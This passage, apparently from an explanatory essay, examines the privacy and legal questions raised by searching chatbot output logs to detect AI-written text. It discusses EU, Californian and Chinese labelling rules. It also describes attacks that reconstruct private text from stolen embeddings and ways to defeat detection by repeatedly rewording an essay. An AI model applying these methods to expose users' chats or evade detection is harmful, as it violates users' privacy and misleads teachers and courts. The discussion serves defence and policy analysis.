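| GTR-base, an older open encoder | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Training the two models for OpenAI's encoder took about two and a half days on five graphics cards, so a determined thief could do it. Vec2text did even better in 2023, recovering 92% of 32-token texts under its best settings. The health requests may have been easy to recover partly because many follow the same pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of...", but a provider still would not want people to recover them.

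Longer texts should be harder to reconstruct from their embeddings. *Rep2Text* (2025) reports a similar attack on a language model's internal representation of a text. A score for recovered words fell from 0.46 for 16-token texts to 0.30 for 256-token texts, although the topic usually remained recognisable. That representation isn't a search embedding, so the figures may differ for a log. If the pattern holds, splitting outputs into chunks, which helps a search find borrowed passages, also makes the text easier to recover from the embeddings.

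With the stolen embeddings and access to the encoder, the driver's colleague could test guesses on his own computer, with no query limit, so he might not need to recover the text. Keeping the encoder secret would help, because the attacks that *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reviews all need either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. But several companies sharing an encoder for a joint index couldn't easily keep it secret.

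Providers can also add noise to the embeddings, commonly a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01 for each number. In an embedding of 768 numbers and length 1, this lowers the similarity score of an exact copy from 1 to about 0.96, so the search still works well. This noise used to stop the vec2text attack, but in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to remove it. Their method raised a standard measure of overlap with the original text by about 154% over the earlier attack. The starting point was low, so noise still offers some protection, but less than its users assumed.

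### Hiding the query from the provider

The person who submits a text also gives up some privacy. A teacher has to send the provider an essay that a student may have written without a chatbot, and a journalist might want to check a confidential document.

Cryptography can hide the query, for example by splitting it between two companies that promise not to share their parts with each other. In the earlier example, the candidate's embedding was (0.8, 0.6) and the closest stored one was (0.6, 0.8), with a similarity of 0.96. The teacher's computer could send (5, −3) to one company and (−4.2, 3.6) to the other, which add up to the candidate's embedding. The first company computes 5 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the second computes −4.2 × 0.6 + 3.6 × 0.8 = 0.36. The teacher's computer adds the results and gets 0.96. Real systems choose the numbers so that neither part alone reveals anything about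 the query.

Henzinger and colleagues built a system called Tiptoe in 2023 that needs only one company to run it. The user's computer encrypts the query's embedding, and the servers compute with the encrypted version, which they cannot decrypt. A search of 360 million web pages took as much computing as one processor core does in 145 seconds, and exchanged about 57 megabytes with the user. It was less accurate than an ordinary embedding search, ranking the best page 7.7th on average instead of 2.3rd. That would be a serious problem for a log search, which needs to find the closest entry.

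The servers have to process every entry, because skipping some would reveal roughly what the query was about. At Tiptoe's speed, a search of 134 billion replies would take about 15 core-hours per chunk, or 285 for a 2,000-word essay. The unencrypted search that Krishna and colleagues timed would need about 35 core-hours per chunk at that scale. This suggests that private search is slow mainly because it can't use the shortcuts that speed up ordinary large searches, not because of the encryption. Newer systems may be faster.

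Hiding queries from the provider also makes the driver less safe, because the provider can't notice somebody submitting 50 versions of the same letter. Tiptoe also sends the person searching the scores of many entries, so the provider would need more cryptography to return only a yes or no.

### Who might search, and who could object?

The main options differ in the errors they would probably cause and in who could challenge them:

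| Who searches | Likely error | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider alone | It clears itself after an incomplete search | An opponent in court |
| Courts | They treat a gap in the log as proof that the model didn't write something | Both sides, with their own experts |
| Vetted researchers | They count coincidental matches as AI influence | Other researchers, if they can repeat the search |
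| Teachers | They punish an innocent student | The student, if she can see the evidence |
| The public | Someone exposes a private chat or makes a false accusation online | Often nobody |

Krishna and colleagues note that a provider avoids the risk of leaks through queries if it keeps the log to itself and uses it only to defend itself in court. This protects each user's privacy from other users, but outsiders have to trust the provider's account of what it found.

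Courts have the best procedures for testing evidence, but they are far too slow and expensive for a dispute over a school essay. Researchers could do useful work with little harm, since they usually need totals rather than users' names.

Public access would also make the search easier to defeat. A student could submit her essay, reword it and try again until the search found nothing. If each new version had a 20% chance of escaping, independently of the others, she would have an 89% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Krishna and colleagues suggest that providers look for such series of similar queries. They also point out that nobody can practise against a private copy of the detector, because only the provider has the log.

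Teachers are the hardest case because they have good reasons to want the search but could also misuse it. A student who wants to contest a match needs to see the stored output, its date and which account received it, none of which a yes-or-no answer provides. But if the match is in a stranger's account, showing her these details would expose the stranger.

It might be better to search only the student's own account, with her permission. She could see any match without learning about anyone else, and the driver's colleague couldn't use the service to spy on him. There would also be far fewer coincidental matches, because on the earlier estimate the average ChatGPT user receives about 112 replies a month, while the whole log gains 134 billion. But the student might have another account or use a service that stores nothing, and her permission might not be entirely voluntary if refusing made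 her look guilty.

### Can detection override the right to erasure?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that a company erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs the data for their original purpose. A chat linked to somebody's account is normally personal data. The student could therefore ask the provider to erase the milk answer before her teacher searched for it.

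Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI text justifies temporarily overriding such requests. They cite the regulation's exceptions for freedom of expression and information and for legal claims, and suggest that a third, for legal obligations, might apply in future. As a precedent, they mention that OpenAI already kept deleted chats for 30 days to check them for abuse.

The argument is convincing when there is an actual lawsuit. If somebody sues over a defamatory text, the provider has good reason to keep outputs that may show where the text came from, and a court may order it to keep them, as a court did in the New York Times case.

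The GDPR's exceptions to the right to erasure are a weak justification for storing everyone's deleted chats in case somebody wants to trace one later. Each exception applies only as far as keeping the data is necessary, and watermarks can make text detectable without such a store. The exception for legal claims wouldn't normally cover a teacher's suspicion. The one for freedom of expression could even count against storage, because people may write less freely if they can't delete what they wrote. The GDPR also restricts the reuse of data for new purposes, so permission to check chats for abuse doesn't automatically allow a provider to search them on behalf of schools.

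For schoolwork, the override may hardly matter, because the usual 30-day delay before deletion would often outlast the assignment.

### What labelling laws require

Krishna and colleagues thought a legal obligation might come, and it has arrived only in part. The EU's AI Act has a rule on marking AI-generated content, but the rule doesn't require providers to keep a log. It has covered older AI systems as well as new ones since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*.

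In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) lists logging and fingerprints among the techniques providers may use. The guidelines were to apply only once the Commission had formally adopted them in all languages. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the first draft of the voluntary code required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary", but the final version makes both optional.

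The final text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) suggests logging for text and fingerprinting for sound and pictures, though neither is enough by itself. A provider that keeps a log for this purpose may store only outputs, must give users control over what it logs and for how long, and must delete the entries once they have served their purpose. The code states that it creates no general commitment to keep prompts.

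These limits would make such a log much less useful for tracing ideas. Without the prompt, nobody could tell whether the student had supplied the explanation herself. Under the guidelines, providers also should not process information about a text's creator for marking and detection. A log kept under these rules could show that the model had written a paragraph about milk, but not that the student had received it. A student with something to hide could presumably use her control over the log to switch it off.

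The code's watermarking rules exempt very short texts, which Freshfields interprets as anything under 200 tokens. A log search needs only about 50 tokens, so it could still cover many short answers that carry no watermark.

The code fits poorly with some of their other safeguards. It gives schools, researchers and the media free use of detection tools with no limit on requests, but also encourages rate limits against attacks. It requires providers to delete submitted texts immediately after checking them, apart from minimal security records, which makes a series of similar guesses harder to spot. It also encourages tools that don't need access to a text's meaning. A hash would meet that condition but miss rewordings, which an embedding can find because it contains the meaning.

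The code lets providers limit text watermark detection to verified experts, including schools, because the results can be misleading. It doesn't make clear whether providers could limit log searches in the same way.

The guidelines also require AI rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning to carry its own mark, but exempt grammar corrections and translations. A humanizer that obeyed EU law would therefore have to mark its output as AI text, which would defeat its purpose.

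California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers to offer the public a free detection tool for images, video and sound. It doesn't cover text or require providers to store outputs.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, do cover text. Providers must add a visible label to AI text in many cases and put hidden information in the files they produce, but a student can remove both by copying only the paragraph she wants. Users may ask for text without the visible label, in which case the provider must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a log, but the record lists recipients rather than storing outputs that could be searched.

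### Should providers keep outputs for years?

The case for long retention is accountability. Chatbots answer billions of questions, and if they spread a false claim or a political slogan, somebody should be able to find out when it first appeared and how often, which isn't possible with a log that lasts only 30 days. Krishna and colleagues add that providers already store outputs to monitor abuse and improve their models. On this view, refusing outside searches barely reduces surveillance of users, and only the provider benefits from the log.

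The case against keeping logs is that people tell chatbots things they would tell hardly anyone else. Hackers, police with a warrant or the other side in a divorce could also obtain a log kept for tracing essays. Safeguards on searches don't protect users if someone obtains the whole log. People who know their chats will be kept for years may also stop asking about an illness or an abusive partner, even if nobody ever searches the log.

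The two sides often have different searches in mind. To trace one student's paragraph, a provider needs to keep her chats for only a few weeks. Measuring an AI's influence takes years of data, but it doesn't require everyone's chats. A provider could delete most outputs on the usual schedule and keep a random 1%, with identifying details removed, under the control of an independent archive. If an explanation appeared in 100,000 answers, about 1,000 would be in the sample, enough to show when it became common. A single output, such as the driver's letter, would have a 99% chance of being left out of the sample.

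The sample wouldn't show who said something first, because the earliest output would probably be missing. It would also have to exclude users who had asked for erasure, unless the remaining text was truly anonymous, which is hard to guarantee for a letter about a milk round. But it would be enough to answer most questions about influence, and it would expose far fewer people than a complete log.
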